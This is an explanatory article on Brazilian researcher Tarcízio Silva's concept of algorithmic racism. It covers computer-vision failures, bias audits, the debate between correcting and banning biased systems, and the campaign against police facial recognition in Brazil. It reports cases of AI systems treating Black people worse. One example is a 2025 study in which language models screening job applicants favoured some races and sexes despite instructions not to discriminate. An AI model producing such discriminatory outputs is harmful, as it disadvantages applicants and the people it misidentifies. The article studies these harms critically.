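# Tarcízio Silva on Algorithmic Racism and AI Regulation in Brazil

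## Tarcízio Silva's career and the cases he documented

Tarcízio Silva is a Brazilian researcher who studies racial discrimination in digital technologies, especially artificial intelligence (AI). He wrote *Racismo Algorítmico* (2022), one of the first books in Brazil on the subject, and started an online catalogue of cases in which software harmed or demeaned Black people. "Algorithmic racism" is his term for the way digital technologies, and the ideas that promote them, sort people, resources and violence along racial lines. He wants a ban on facial recognition in public spaces, and in 2023 he took that demand to the Brazilian Senate, which was working on a bill to regulate AI.

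### From social media research to AI policy

Silva comes from Bahia, a north-eastern state with one of Brazil's largest populations of African descent, and took a master's degree in communication at its federal university, UFBA. His coursework there included very few Black authors. In an interview for Mozilla Foundation's *Meet Tarcizio Silva Exposing Algorithmic Racism* (2022), he insisted that works by Black authors existed and that others had made them invisible. Much of his work since has consisted of finding such writing, translating it and bringing it to Brazilian readers.

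Silva began in social media research, editing books on methods for monitoring and studying the platforms. By 2019 he was director of research at IBPAD, a Brazilian data analysis institute, and a doctoral student in human and social sciences at the Federal University of ABC (UFABC), in Greater São Paulo. His interest had by then shifted from users' behavior to how the platforms treated them. That June, his *Racismo Algorítmico em Plataformas Digitais* drew on about fifteen years of research into racial bias on services such as Facebook, Twitter and YouTube.

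The Mozilla Foundation, the US non-profit behind the Firefox browser, awarded him two fellowships, but its pages give different dates for the senior one. *Tarcizio Silva* lists him as both a Tech + Society Fellow and a Senior Tech Policy Fellow in 2021, while *Senior Fellow, Tech Policy* dates the senior fellowship to 2023–2025. The later dates are probably right, since the foundation's 2022 profile still listed him in the Tech + Society programme.

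That first fellowship placed him at Ação Educativa, an education non-profit in São Paulo. He asked teachers across Brazil for lesson plans on technology and racism for pupils aged 6 to 17, and planned to put 35 of them online for free. He also surveyed 113 Afro-Brazilian technology specialists about the obstacles they faced. Their most common complaint, which surprised him, was that nobody listened when Black people talked about technology. He called the survey "a small report", and 113 people are too few to represent the whole profession. The second fellowship focused on policy. He followed Brazil's AI legislation and worked with the communities that AI systems affect.

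In *Inteligência Artificial Responsável*, Silva listed his other affiliations as of 2023 for his Senate appearance. He was a researcher at Desvelar ("to unveil"), a racial justice and technology project he had founded, and a collaborator at Tecla, Ação Educativa's technology project. He was also a member of Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of Brazilian digital rights organisations whose published positions are not necessarily his.

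Mozilla's dates end in 2025, and what he has done since is less clear. The biographical note in Araújo, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Racismo algorítmico, justiça epistêmica e reexistência digital*, a long interview from December of that year, describes him as the holder of a doctorate from UFABC and the author of his book, and names no employer. (The Silva among the authors is Kleber Silva, one of the four interviewers.)

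### Machines that learn from an unequal past

Most of the systems Silva writes about use machine learning. Developers collect many examples with the right answers attached, such as labeled photographs, instead of writing out rules. A program then adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs match those answers as closely as it can, and applies the same numbers to new cases. Silva told Sesc São Paulo (2019), a cultural institution whose press later published his book, that what people call AI is largely the recognition and reproduction of patterns in existing databases.

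Race can affect this process in at least two ways. First, the examples may leave people out. If few of the training photographs show dark-skinned faces, mistakes on those faces add little to the program's total error, so training does little to correct them. Second, the examples may be complete but record unfair treatment. A program trained on arrest records learns whom the police arrested, not who committed crimes. More data helps with the first problem but may not fix the second.

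Silva told Sesc that such systems reproduce inequality and also intensify it. The second claim is stronger and needs a further explanation. One possible explanation is a feedback loop in which police patrol where the program sends them, record more offences there, and feed those records back into the program.

Computer vision is software that labels or identifies what is in an image. Facial recognition is the kind that compares a face with stored faces to find out whose it is. Pablo Nunes, who coordinated research at a Brazilian network of public security observatories, explained in Brasil de Fato (2019) how it works. The system measures the distances between selected points on the face, never analysing the whole face, and calculates the probability that it belongs to a person in the database. Those distances change as people age, yawn or blink, so a face is a less stable identifier than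 a fingerprint. Newer systems learn what to measure from training faces, so the choice of those faces matters more. Both kinds of system produce a probability, and somebody has to decide how high it must be before a guard or police officer acts on it.

Silva does not always keep the two terms apart. In the Sesc interview he listed HP computers, Facebook and the selfie-editing app FaceApp as failures of "facial recognition", although a selfie editor doesn't identify anyone. The distinction matters because the harms differ. A camera that cannot find a Black person's face shuts that person out of a service, while a police system that matches the face to the wrong name can get the person arrested.

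Silva's work also depends on the idea of structural racism, the view that institutions acting together, and not only prejudiced individuals, reproduce racial hierarchy. In a Brazilian example he gave Araújo and colleagues, soap operas leave out Black characters, few Black women sit in parliament, and universities were historically closed to most of the population. These exclusions sustain one another because together they determine whom the public sees as a credible representative or a full human being. He also pointed to Black defendants whose convictions for stealing food reach the higher courts. Several judges have to accept such a conviction, and in his account they do so partly because the media have taught everyone what a criminal looks like.

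Brazilians choose their own race or colour in the census. In 2022, 45.3% chose *parda* (brown or mixed), 43.5% *branca* (white) and 10.2% *preta* (black); most of the rest were Indigenous or of East Asian descent. Brazilian law counts the *preta* and *parda* groups together as the Black population, a majority of about 55.5%. In its 2022 profile, the Mozilla Foundation compared a similar figure, 56%, with a prison population that was 67% Black or mixed-race. Policing, sentencing and poverty could all contribute to this gap, though the percentages alone aren't enough to establish its cause. Someone who takes the structural view would expect all three to contribute.

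Many Brazilians long described their country as a "racial democracy", where racial mixture had ended racism. Silva told Sesc that this idea hid any honest debate about race, and that the belief that mathematics is neutral does the same for technology. He calls the combination "double opacity". If he is right, a person whom a system has mistreated has to convince others that software can discriminate, and that Brazil has racism for it to absorb, before anyone looks at the case.

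### The timeline of algorithmic racism

Silva used the *Linha do Tempo do Racismo Algorítmico* (timeline of algorithmic racism) to argue from cases. It grew out of his doctoral research and was online by 2019. Desvelar, which he began in 2020, now has an interactive timeline on its site. He told Araújo and colleagues that the project recorded, mapped and visualised cases, and that years of maintaining it fed into the book.

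In a Brasil de Fato article, Alex Hercog and Paulo Victor Melo of the media-rights group Intervozes listed typical entries in Silva's collection of cases. A case appears to qualify if somebody has documented a digital system treating Black people worse or depicting them in a degrading way, with no minimum level of harm. In one entry, Google Photos tagged pictures of young Black people with the word "gorilla", a computer vision error. Another concerns Google systems that let companies target African Americans with advertisements about crime. That case involves no image, and the software may have worked as its designers intended. A third concerns programs that claim to read emotions from faces and that linked Black athletes with negative categories. Silva groups these as online racial microaggressions, a term from psychology for everyday slights that the person responsible may not notice.

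Most of the companies that Hercog and Melo could name were foreign, but the pattern was not. In October 2019, they report, a Google search in Portuguese for "black woman teaching" led to pornography. The same search for "woman teaching" or "white woman teaching" did not. This is unusually good evidence for a single anecdote, because it carries its own comparison: only the word for race changed. By 2024 Silva and Silva (2024), in *Inteligência Artificial e Discriminação Racial no Brasil*, could list several kinds of harm that the Brazilian press had recorded, including facial recognition in public places, the moderation of posts and advertisements, and the precarious conditions of platform workers. (The co-author is Fernanda dos Santos Rodrigues Silva.)

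The latest published count comes from outside the project. *Desvelando la Discriminación Algorítmica* (Cardoso, Vásquez Donoso and Lima, 2024) analysed 145 Desvelar cases from 2010 to 2024.

The 145 cases prove that the harms happen and show that they come in several kinds, from insulting labels to biased searches. Silva complains that companies pass off frequent errors as isolated incidents, and a long public list makes that excuse harder to use. Auditors and legislators can also use the list to decide where to look.

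The list cannot be used to calculate how often these systems fail, because nobody knows how many photographs, searches or advertisements lie behind each entry. Since cases are included on the basis of race, only entries with a built-in comparison, such as the search for teachers, can show that Black people fare worse than others. Silva told senators that people were recording harms at an accelerating pace, but that might be because there was more harm or because more journalists were looking for it.

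The mix of cases is probably skewed too, because a user sees an offensive photo tag at once and can post a screenshot, while someone whom a scoring system ranks lower for a job may never find out. Silva is therefore likely right that the cases in his book are a tiny fraction of the total, but they can't be used to estimate that total.

A catalogue of cases can't show whether different systems fail on the same faces, so researchers need designed tests for that. *Estudo brasileiro examina falhas dos sistemas atuais de reconhecimento facial* (Rossini, 2026) reports on a test at Unicamp, a state university in São Paulo, in which three AI architectures all failed on the same faces. This result makes one badly built product a poor explanation, but the systems may have had similar gaps in their training data, or the images may have been hard for some other reason.

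Desvelar did not try to collect a representative sample of cases. According to its site, people should publicise and analyse cases so that they can react to the harms collectively. An archive with that purpose should include the clearest and most shocking examples, though selecting cases this way would bias a statistical sample.

### The 2020 volume and its Afro-diasporic perspectives

In 2020 Silva edited *Comunidades, Algoritmos e Ativismos Digitais: olhares afrodiaspóricos* (Communities, Algorithms and Digital Activisms: Afro-diasporic Perspectives). "Afro-diasporic" refers to the peoples the slave trade scattered from Africa and their descendants. The book was a practical response to the reading lists he had as a student. It brought together Brazilian researchers such as Fernanda Carrera, who wrote about racism and sexism in image banks, and authors from elsewhere such as the Ethiopian-born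 cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane, who wrote about the "algorithmic colonisation" of Africa. Silva included his own 2019 paper on microaggressions.

It also carried a Portuguese translation of a chapter by Ruha Benjamin, a US sociologist whom Silva counts among his main influences. Benjamin uses the term "carceral imagination" for the habit of picturing the future of technology as more control and punishment, which makes cameras seem like the first response to a social problem. In the chapter, she asks scholars to go beyond studying racialised processes and to bring a race-critical study of science and technology to every part of social life that this prison logic now stifles. Silva says this appeal guides his own research.

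Brazilian readers were joining a largely American debate, which Silva divides into two waves. In the first, from the 1990s, US scholars such as Oscar Gandy Jr. and Alondra Nelson studied how Silicon Valley's products and ideology deepened inequality in the United States. In the second, after 2011, researchers such as Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru examined datasets and audited working systems.

Silva adds to this a Brazilian line of thought, from writers such as Lélia Gonzalez, Abdias Nascimento and Sueli Carneiro, and three conditions he considers particular to Brazil. Support for carceral technology crosses party lines, and Bahia, which led the way on facial recognition in public spaces, had a centre-left government. Brazilians still deny that racism exists. Researchers who criticise a global technology company also face its local lobbyists, think tanks and the university laboratories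 it funds. The last two conditions are surely matters of degree, since US critics also face denial and corporate money.

Araújo and Sales (2026), in *Regimes discursivos de denúncia do racismo algorítmico na Algorithmic Justice League*, compared the websites of Desvelar and the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded in the United States in 2016, to identify how they differ. They took eight sections or texts from each site in October 2025. The American group writes about harms, impacts and accountability, and invites users to report their own experiences with algorithmic systems. Desvelar writes about structural racism and racial justice, and treats AI as a new way for an old Brazilian hierarchy to persist.

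Sixteen texts can show how the two groups present themselves, but not much about what either achieves. Still, the difference matters in practice, because someone who sees a measurable harm will want to test and repair the system. A person who focuses on the hierarchy behind that harm has reason to ask whether the police or a company should have the system at all, even once it works.

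## Algorithmic racism as a structural harm or a correctable error

Engineers usually treat racial bias as a measurable difference in how well a system works for different groups. Silva uses the term "algorithmic racism" more broadly, and most of his disagreement with people who want to repair AI systems comes from this broader meaning.

### What the definition covers

Silva set out the concept of algorithmic racism in his 2022 book and restated it for Araújo and colleagues in 2025. In the 2025 version, he defined it as the way that, in a world shaped by white supremacy, technologies and "sociotechnical imaginaries" order social classification, resources and violence by race, to the detriment of minoritised groups. He calls this ordering an extra layer of structural racism that makes racial exploitation harder to see.

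Silva's account of algorithmic racism includes sociotechnical imaginaries, the shared pictures of what technology can do and what future it should bring. A speech or a sales brochure can therefore be part of algorithmic racism before any software has made a mistake. *Necropolítica algorítmica* (Silva, 2023), the Spanish translation of the book's fourth chapter, gives the example of João Doria, then governor of São Paulo, who opened a biometric laboratory in 2020 and boasted that it found criminals before they committed the crime. "White supremacy" in this account means a social order that keeps white people at the top, so a result can be racist without anyone intending it.

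The same chapter, translated into English as *Algorithmic Necropolitics* (Silva, 2023), gives examples of all three kinds of ordering. For social classification, Silva uses COMPAS, a program that gives US judges a score from 1 to 10 for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Its 137 variables include how often defendants have moved house, whether a school ever suspended them and how many of their friends have been arrested. No question mentions race, but Ruha Benjamin argues that the answers reflect how much racism has already affected someone's chances. For resources, Silva uses software that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It treated past spending as a measure of illness. Since doctors and insurers had spent less on Black patients, those patients were much sicker than white patients with the same score. For violence, he uses cases where police stop or arrest someone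 after a false match.

The hospital case also illustrates what Silva means by added opacity. A patient can challenge a doctor who ignores her pain, but once a program has merged thousands of such decisions into a score, she has no particular person to challenge, and the score looks like a neutral calculation.

One difficulty with the definition is that it includes a cause. A single test can show that a program fails more often on dark skin, but not that white supremacy produced the failure. Silva has to infer that from a pattern across many systems and institutions, so his argument depends heavily on his catalogue of cases.

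### The book and its intellectual debts

Silva finished *Racismo Algorítmico: inteligência artificial e discriminação nas redes digitais* in October 2020, and it was published in February 2022, before ChatGPT's release. It was his first solo book, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *When AI Replicates Racial Discrimination*. Edições Sesc sold it only as an e-book. The most detailed published summary is Anderson Fontes da Silva's review, *Racismo algorítmico* (2023), which covers all six chapters.

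The book's first chapter covers racist attacks against Black Brazilians such as the actress Taís Araújo and the journalist Maria Júlia Coutinho. The second explains machine learning and contrasts it with the older "symbolic" AI, in which programmers write explicit rules. The third covers search engines and face filters, and the fourth policing, courts and hospitals. In the fifth, Silva goes back before computers to Kodak film, which took white skin as its standard, and to the spirometer, a device for measuring lung capacity that was used to support the claim that Black people were suited to farm labor. The last chapter covers responses, including audits, boycotts and White Collar Crime Zones, a project that redirected predictive policing toward financial crime by mapping where it was likely.

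Silva credits the computing scholar Syed Mustafa Ali as one of the first to formulate the term "algorithmic racism". Ali argued that the West's dystopian visions of the future depend on demonising a colonial Other, such as Black people or Islam, and that this helps make one path of technological development look like the only possible one. The imaginaries in Silva's definition draw heavily on that argument and on Benjamin's "carceral imagination". Silva takes the term "epistemicide", the destruction or dismissal of a people's knowledge, from the Brazilian philosopher Sueli Carneiro.

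Carneiro was reading the philosopher Charles Mills, whose work Silva uses to explain why nothing changes. Mills held that white people maintain an unspoken "racial contract" with the help of an "epistemology of ignorance", a pattern of not knowing that benefits those who have it. Silva applies this to the companies that pass off frequent errors as isolated cases. They can do this, he told Araújo and colleagues, because the people harmed belong to groups with little power, and everyone else can go on believing that the systems are efficient.

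Money explains part of this without Mills, since testing is expensive and a company saves money by waiting for complaints. Mills offers a reason why customers and the public put up with it. His theory is hard to refute, though, because it fits both a company that ignores an error and one that apologises and calls the error unusual.

### Nine failures of computer vision

Silva had tried out much of this in an academic article, *Visão computacional e racismo algorítmico* (Silva, 2020). It covers nine public failures between 2009 and 2019, including HP webcams that didn't follow a Black man's face and a FaceApp filter that "beautified" selfies by lightening the skin. For each case, Silva lists the harm and its "technical" cause, putting the word in quotation marks himself.

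In eight of the nine, that cause includes both an insufficient dataset and a lack of testing. An engineer could accept this column and start fixing the faults. Silva asks why rich companies needed outsiders to point out such basic faults, and he draws his answer from the Brazilian psychologist Cida Bento, who described whiteness as a position of privilege that its holders never describe as racial. Developers who see white users as just "users" don't notice whom they left out. When FaceApp's chief executive called the whitening an unfortunate side effect of the training data, Silva replied that companies use such excuses to avoid responsibility for choosing the data.

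The remaining case is Kairos, a US company whose app told more than five million people what percentage Black, White, Asian, Hispanic or "Other" they looked. Brian Brackeen, its Black chief executive, withdrew the app in 2018 because those categories could not represent people's diversity. More photographs would not have solved this problem, because someone had chosen to sort the world's faces into five American categories and the program could only apply that choice more or less consistently.

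The tests in the article come from separate studies. Lauren Rhue compared photographs of Black and white athletes and found that emotion-reading software from Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ consistently assigned more negative emotions to the Black athletes. Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern tested eight image recognition systems of the kind used in self-driving cars and found that accuracy could be 5% lower for dark-skinned pedestrians. In his table, Silva describes this result as self-driving cars being more likely to run over Black people. That is a reasonable fear, but the researchers only measured how well the systems detected pedestrians in images.

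### How a thermometer became a gun

The clearest example in the book is from April 2020, when people were using handheld thermometers to check for Covid-19. Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated systems, uploaded two photographs to Google Vision, which labels the contents of images. By Silva's account, the top label for a thermometer in a white hand was "technology", with a confidence score of 68%. For a thermometer in a Black person's hand, it was "gun", at 88%, with "firearm" at 65%.

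Google has not published the training images, so the origin of the error can only be inferred. If the pictures that people tagged "gun" often show dark hands, or few pictures show dark hands holding ordinary tools, skin color helps predict the tag, and the program will use it. Nobody has to enter skin color as a variable, because it is already in the pixels. The tagging adds other problems. In *Unchecked use of computer vision by police carries high risks of discrimination*, Agathe Balayn, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, told Kayser-Bril that workers who earn a few cents per task have strong reasons to work fast and meet the client's expectations.

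The percentages that Silva calls "accuracy" are confidence scores. A score of 88% shows how strongly the image matches what the program has learned about guns, not how often the program is right. The scores for "gun" and "firearm" add up to more than 100%, so the program is not dividing a single total among the labels.

Dozens of people on Twitter objected that the thermometer was at a different angle in the two photographs. In response, a developer, Bart Nagel, cropped the picture of the dark hand and ran it twice, once with the hand unchanged and once with it edited to look white. The "gun" label appeared at 61% for the dark hand and disappeared for the white one. The angle was the same in both versions, so it can't explain the difference. But cropping alone had lowered the score by 27 points, so the critics were right that differences other than skin color can affect the result.

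*AlgorithmWatch identifies racial bias in Google Vision Cloud algorithm; Google apologises* (Kayser-Bril, 2020) reports Google's response. Tracy Frey, a Google director, called the result unacceptable and said the company was "deeply sorry for any harm this may have caused". She also said that objects had been mistaken for firearms across a range of skin tones, and that Google had found no evidence of systemic bias. Silva gives a less flattering account, in which Google apologised to anyone who may have been offended and admitted that by the time somebody complains, a biased model has already harmed many others. That admission seems at odds with Google's denial of systemic bias.

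The repair adjusted the confidence scores so that the service showed "gun" only at a high level of certainty. If, to use invented numbers, the cut-off rises from 60 to 90, an object that scores 88 in a dark hand and 50 in a white one no longer gets the "gun" label in either. But an object that scores 93 and 70, which used to get the label in both hands, now gets it only in the dark one. The new cut-off prevents many false alarms and misses some real guns, but on its own it does not remove the link between dark skin and weapons.

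Later tests suggest that such links survived elsewhere in the service. In *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, Kayser-Bril reports that a dark overlay on the skin of cartoon characters was usually enough for Google Vision to label them as animals. Google had dealt with the "gorilla" error in Google Photos by removing the label altogether, even for gorillas. Kayser-Bril concedes that without an independent audit, nobody outside the company can identify the precise causes.

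### The case for repair

People who see bias as a correctable fault can accept all of this and reply that Google chose an easy fix. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, two former employees who had worked on the photo system said the gorilla error happened because the company had not put enough photographs of Black people into the training collection. On this view, a fault with a specific cause has a specific remedy, and "racism" is an unhelpful diagnosis because it gives the same name to an incomplete dataset, a badly chosen target and a hostile police force, which each need a different response.

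The best-known evidence that such errors can be corrected is *Gender Shades* (2018), an audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, sorted them by skin type and sex, and ran them through commercial programs that classify faces as male or female. Buolamwini and Deborah Raji published a second audit in 2019, after the companies updated their products.

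| Company | Error, lighter-skinned men, 2018 | Error, darker-skinned women, 2018 | Error, darker-skinned women, second audit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |

In the second audit, Amazon and Kairos, which the first had left out, still had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for darker-skinned women, so publicity probably drove the repairs. Buolamwini and Gebru's photographs were a test set, and the companies in the first audit made the improvements. Silva's 2020 article mistakenly credits the two researchers with building a training set and a more accurate system of their own.

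The hospital software is an even better example of a correctable error, because the fault lay in using spending as the prediction target. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, who discovered the problem in 2019, worked with the manufacturer to replace spending with a measure that included patients' health. With the new measure, the excess illness among Black patients at a given score fell by 84%. Silva's chapter uses their analysis of the problem but doesn't mention this correction.

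Results for language models complicate both positions. In 2025 Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks had models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which have since been replaced, screen job applicants. Instructions not to discriminate had worked in simple tests but failed when the researchers added realistic details about the employer. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between groups, with the models favoring Black applicants over white ones and women over men. Race still affected decisions, but Silva's definition does not cover bias in that direction. Karvonen and Marks cut the difference to below 2.5% in open models by editing the internal signals for race and sex, which only the company can do in a closed model.

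### Silva's reply

Silva supports audits but argues that they cover too little. His 2020 article presents Buolamwini's work as one of the responsible alternatives, and in 2025 he still wanted audits alongside regulation, education and refusal. He cites a count of papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, where in 2017 papers on new models outnumbered studies of existing ones by ten to one. He also argues, in the Spanish translation, that how vendors check and sell their systems and which errors government buyers accept matter at least as much as the accuracy figures.

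More importantly, correcting an error requires a right answer. A thermometer should be identified as a thermometer regardless of who holds it, but criminal justice data often provide no such answer. Silva cites an analysis by the Brazilian news agency Pública of 4,000 drug sentences in São Paulo. Among people caught with up to ten grams of marijuana, 68.4% of Black people were classed as traffickers, compared with 18.1% of white people. A program that predicted those outcomes perfectly would reproduce the disparity.

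Fairness constraints, which force a program's error rates to match across groups, don't remove this problem. Suppose a risk score is applied to two groups of 100 people. In both groups, 60% of the people it flags are later rearrested, and it flags 60% of those who are rearrested. If police rearrest 50 people in the first group and 30 in the second, the score wrongly flags 20 of the 50 people who aren't rearrested in the first group (40%) and 12 of the 70 in the second (17%). The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that an imperfect score can't equalise all three percentages while rearrest rates differ. Somebody has to choose which group bears which mistakes, and the rearrest rates themselves depend on where police look.

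Some systems should not be built even if they are accurate. Raji and Buolamwini warned that narrowing gaps in accuracy does not remove the potential for abuse, and Silva points out that IBM was reportedly selling face recognition for surveillance in the United Arab Emirates while promising fairness. Microsoft withdrew its gender-guessing feature in 2022, a few years after repairing it. Gebru later wrote a book-length survey with Remi Denton, *Beyond Fairness in Computer Vision*, whose title suggests a similar shift.

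By 2025 Silva had gone further. When Araújo and colleagues asked him about technologies that work against algorithmic racism, he said that perhaps nobody needs an anti-racist ChatGPT, and that the billions OpenAI and Microsoft burn might do more good if they went to librarians, curators, artists and people who help others learn. He called "decolonising algorithms" an oxymoron in most cases, and said that social media platforms, biometric surveillance in public space and language models that replace workers were beyond repair. His argument rests partly on the claim that machine learning at scale "can't prove itself today", which was already hard to defend for language models, but the question of who should get the money doesn't depend on that claim.

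He makes a partial exception for "expert systems", the symbolic programs from his second chapter. Specialists in a field write and check their rules, so he can imagine egalitarian versions for public and transparent purposes. These systems do have an advantage, because a person can read a rule and object to it. But experts also build racism into their instruments, as the spirometer example in his own book shows. He also does not reject all machine learning. He praises African researchers who build datasets and machine learning models for languages that large companies neglect. He does rule out large-scale learning from personal data for profit or state control.

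Correcting biased systems has worked better where both sides can agree on the correct output, such as what object is in a photograph or how severe an illness is. Silva's structural argument is strongest where the data record how institutions treated people, or where the objection is to the system being used at all. He would probably answer that these latter cases do more damage, though nobody has measured whether they do.

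### Reception

Fontes da Silva's review is wholly favorable. He calls the book necessary and praises it for attacking two myths together, that technology is neutral and that Brazil is a racial democracy. In 2024, Silva and Silva wrote that the vocabulary of algorithmic racism was already in common use in Brazil.

Most academic uses extend the idea. Cyntia Barbosa Oliveira, a sociologist, draws on Silva and the US scholar Safiya Noble to argue that algorithms reproduce and sometimes worsen discrimination. Araújo, Silva and colleagues, who interviewed Tarcízio Silva, edited a journal issue on algorithmic racism "and other exclusions" that includes articles on how AI depicts disabled people. Two 2026 works apply the concept to generative AI, which Tarcízio Silva's book came too early to cover. *Racismo algorítmico e necroalgoritmização*, by Lemos, França and colleagues, uses critical discourse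 analysis to study generative AI. *Branquitude em foco*, published in the same journal as Tarcízio Silva's computer vision article, examines whiteness in AI-generated images.

Maria Alice Silva Santos Félix comes closest to revising Silva's theory, and does so from the left. Her *O racismo algorítmico como expressão do colonialismo digital* uses historical materialism to treat algorithmic racism as an expression of digital colonialism, alongside data extraction and insecure platform work. Little published criticism of Silva's book has come to light, and none from engineers who argue that algorithmic racism is a correctable error. Their silence is weak evidence that they agree with the book, because it is in Portuguese and the technical debate is largely in English. The sharpest criticism on record is from Silva himself, who told Araújo and colleagues that the original edition had been "very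 mild" about the kinds of response that were possible and desirable.

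## Police facial recognition: the case for a ban and the case for regulated use

Silva believes biometric surveillance in public space cannot be fixed. When Araújo and colleagues asked him which case best showed the effect of algorithmic racism on Black people's daily lives, he chose the rush to install facial recognition in Brazil's public spaces. The police systems he objects to film everyone who passes and alert officers when a face resembles one on a list of wanted people.

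### Silva's argument for a ban

His argument starts with unequal errors. If the software confuses dark-skinned faces more often, Black people face more police stops for crimes they had nothing to do with. Silva says there has been a decade of evidence about the technology's technical, political and social problems, and that the cameras multiply anyway. (The *Gender Shades* figures that Brazilian campaigners often quote aren't rates of false matches, since those programs only guessed a person's sex.)

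Correct matches can also be part of the problem, because the penal system has already chosen whom to look for. CESeC, a public security research centre in Rio de Janeiro, identified 184 arrests by facial recognition in 2019, and more than 90% of the people arrested were Black, according to Rápido no Ar's *Reconhecimento facial está presente em todos os estados do Brasil*. CESeC's coordinator, Pablo Nunes, said the typical case was a young Black man arrested for a nonviolent crime, usually a drug offence.

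That percentage covers only the cases with information on race, as Brazil's national human rights council notes in *Resolução nº 17, de 10 de novembro de 2025* (2025). Bahia also accounts for most of the known arrests, and about 80% of its residents are Black, so Black people are less overrepresented than a comparison with the national 55.5% suggests. The percentage mostly reflects who has a warrant against them rather than whom the software misidentifies, but warrants are the relevant measure for Silva's point about the penal system.

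Silva also objects to what the technology costs. He told Rápido no Ar that using biometric data to criminalise Black people and spending money on it that could have improved their lives are two aspects of algorithmic racism. He told Araújo and colleagues that governments buy showy but inaccurate technology partly because middlemen see the state as an easy target for overpriced software. Transparência Brasil's *Position on PL 2338/2020 and biometric identification systems (facial recognition)* puts Bahia's spending on facial recognition since 2019 at R$600 million, and cites an estimate that the money could have paid for 1,500 ambulances, 300 emergency care units and a large hospital. Nunes's September 2025 presentation, *Sistemas de IA no serviço público e em infraestruturas críticas*, reports that some of the Bahian towns that received the cameras had sanitation in fewer than 5% of homes.

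Silva argues that governments of every kind buy facial recognition because of a punitive "carceral imagination", a concept he takes from Ruha Benjamin. His main evidence is his home state, Bahia, which he described to the Mozilla Foundation as one of the most left-leaning in Brazil. The Workers' Party (PT), the country's main centre-left party, has governed it for nearly two decades. Brazil's first arrest by facial recognition took place there, at Salvador's Carnival on 5 March 2019, and the PT governor, Rui Costa, praised the system's results, as Brasil de Fato reported. Silva recalls that Costa had earlier compared military police who killed 12 young men to a striker in front of goal. In October 2019, right-wing president Jair Bolsonaro's Justice Ministry allowed states to buy facial recognition with federal security funds.

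Support crosses party lines, but Silva's explanation of it goes further than this evidence. He says those in power and the white managerial middle class want a way to control and segregate groups they consider undesirable, and expect the violence to fall only on Black and poor people. But voters of every color want less crime, and a governor who answers to them may buy cameras simply because they are visible and quick to install.

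### The campaign and its letter

The campaign for a ban is called Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira, roughly "get my face out of your sights". Its founding demands are in an open letter from Coalizão Direitos na Rede, *Carta aberta pelo banimento total do uso das tecnologias digitais de reconhecimento* (8 March 2022). Silva signed it individually as "Tech + Society Fellow Mozilla", and Ação Educativa, the non-profit that hosted his fellowship, signed as an organisation. The letter is a collective text, so its wording isn't necessarily his. In June 2022 the coalition emailed it to the jurists' commission, the expert group that the Senate had appointed to draft an AI bill.

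The signatories want a ban at every level of government, including on purchases from private contractors, and an end to existing projects. They want governments that have already used the technology to help the people it harmed seek compensation, and to publish the number of arrests and the rates of false positives and false negatives. They also call on companies not to supply such systems and on banks not to finance them. The demands cover only public security, though the signatories also express concern about other biometric surveillance.

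The signatories ask for a ban rather than a moratorium because they don't think better software would help. They argue that constant, indiscriminate surveillance violates people's rights even when the system is supposedly "error-free". People who know that cameras can identify them may stay away from a protest. The signatories add that training the software on more diverse faces, the usual remedy for bias, would make persecuted groups easier to identify and track. On this point the campaign disagrees with anyone who mainly wants the error rates fixed.

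### The case for regulated use

Police forces judge facial recognition mainly by the fugitives it helps them catch. Ferreira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), all from Rio's military police, use this test in *Reconhecimento Facial*. A warrant comes from a judge, officers have a duty to serve it, and no officer can memorise thousands of faces.

For *Ainda sem regulação, estados prendem centenas de pessoas utilizando reconhecimento facial*, Tajra (2024) asked the security departments of Brazil's states for their facial recognition results. Bahia reported 1,547 arrests since 2019, about 90% of the total he could count. Rio de Janeiro reported more than 130 in less than five months. São Paulo had caught 52 wanted people at one football stadium, along with 56 who had broken court orders and 12 with false documents. These are the departments' own numbers from May 2024, and Bahia's total must be higher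 by now. None of the departments said how many of those arrested stayed in prison or how often the system was wrong. CESeC, which tracks cases from outside the government, had found only 509 arrests nationwide between 2019 and 2022, and Nunes said at the time that the real number was much larger.

Supporters also argue that a camera in a bus station might recognise a missing person when nobody else would. Tajra's survey includes no count of missing people found this way, so this benefit remains mostly unproven.

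Tajra interviewed the lawyers Tatiana Campello and Cecília Cunha, who are colleagues. Campello said that whether the technology is good or bad depends on how people use it. Cunha wanted Brazil to regulate the technology rather than block it, with a person always confirming the result, because "the machine can't have the last word".

Comparing facial recognition with what police do now also helps the case for regulated use. In Brazil, officers often show victims an album of suspects' photographs. In the campaign's own guide for lawyers, *Miniguia para juristas sobre o uso de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial*, Moreira (2022) calls this practice one of the main causes of judicial error, because of false memories and because officers lead witnesses. Moreira concedes that facial recognition can look like a solution, but argues that it also fails often. Nobody seems to have compared the two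 methods' error rates in Brazil, and a court would need that comparison.

### How many projects, and how many people

Nunes gave a count of 442 facial recognition projects in September 2025, with 87 million people potentially under watch. Rápido no Ar had reported 195 projects in the second half of 2023, and CESeC/DPU's *Mapeando a Vigilância Biométrica* (2025), a survey with the Federal Public Defender's Office, listed 337 active ones and 81 million people. Expansion has continued in 2026. Silva and Corrêa, in *Reconhecimento facial e racismo estrutural*, use the concept of algorithmic racism to criticise RS Atento, a programme that Rio Grande do Sul launched in April. (This Silva is Elisa Inácio da Silva.)

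The counts come from CESeC's monitoring project, O Panóptico, which gathers them from news reports, official gazettes, social media and freedom of information requests. Projeto Panóptico's *Metodologia de monitoramento* defines a project as active from the moment a government invites bids, so some active projects aren't yet filming anyone. For the population estimate, the researchers add up the 2022 census populations of all towns with cameras in use or on test in public places, counting each town once. One camera in the centre of São Paulo would therefore add more than 11 million people to the total. The 87 million people described as "potentially under watch" are best read as the population of the places that have the technology. CESeC also signed the campaign's letter, although its published method makes the numbers easy to interpret.

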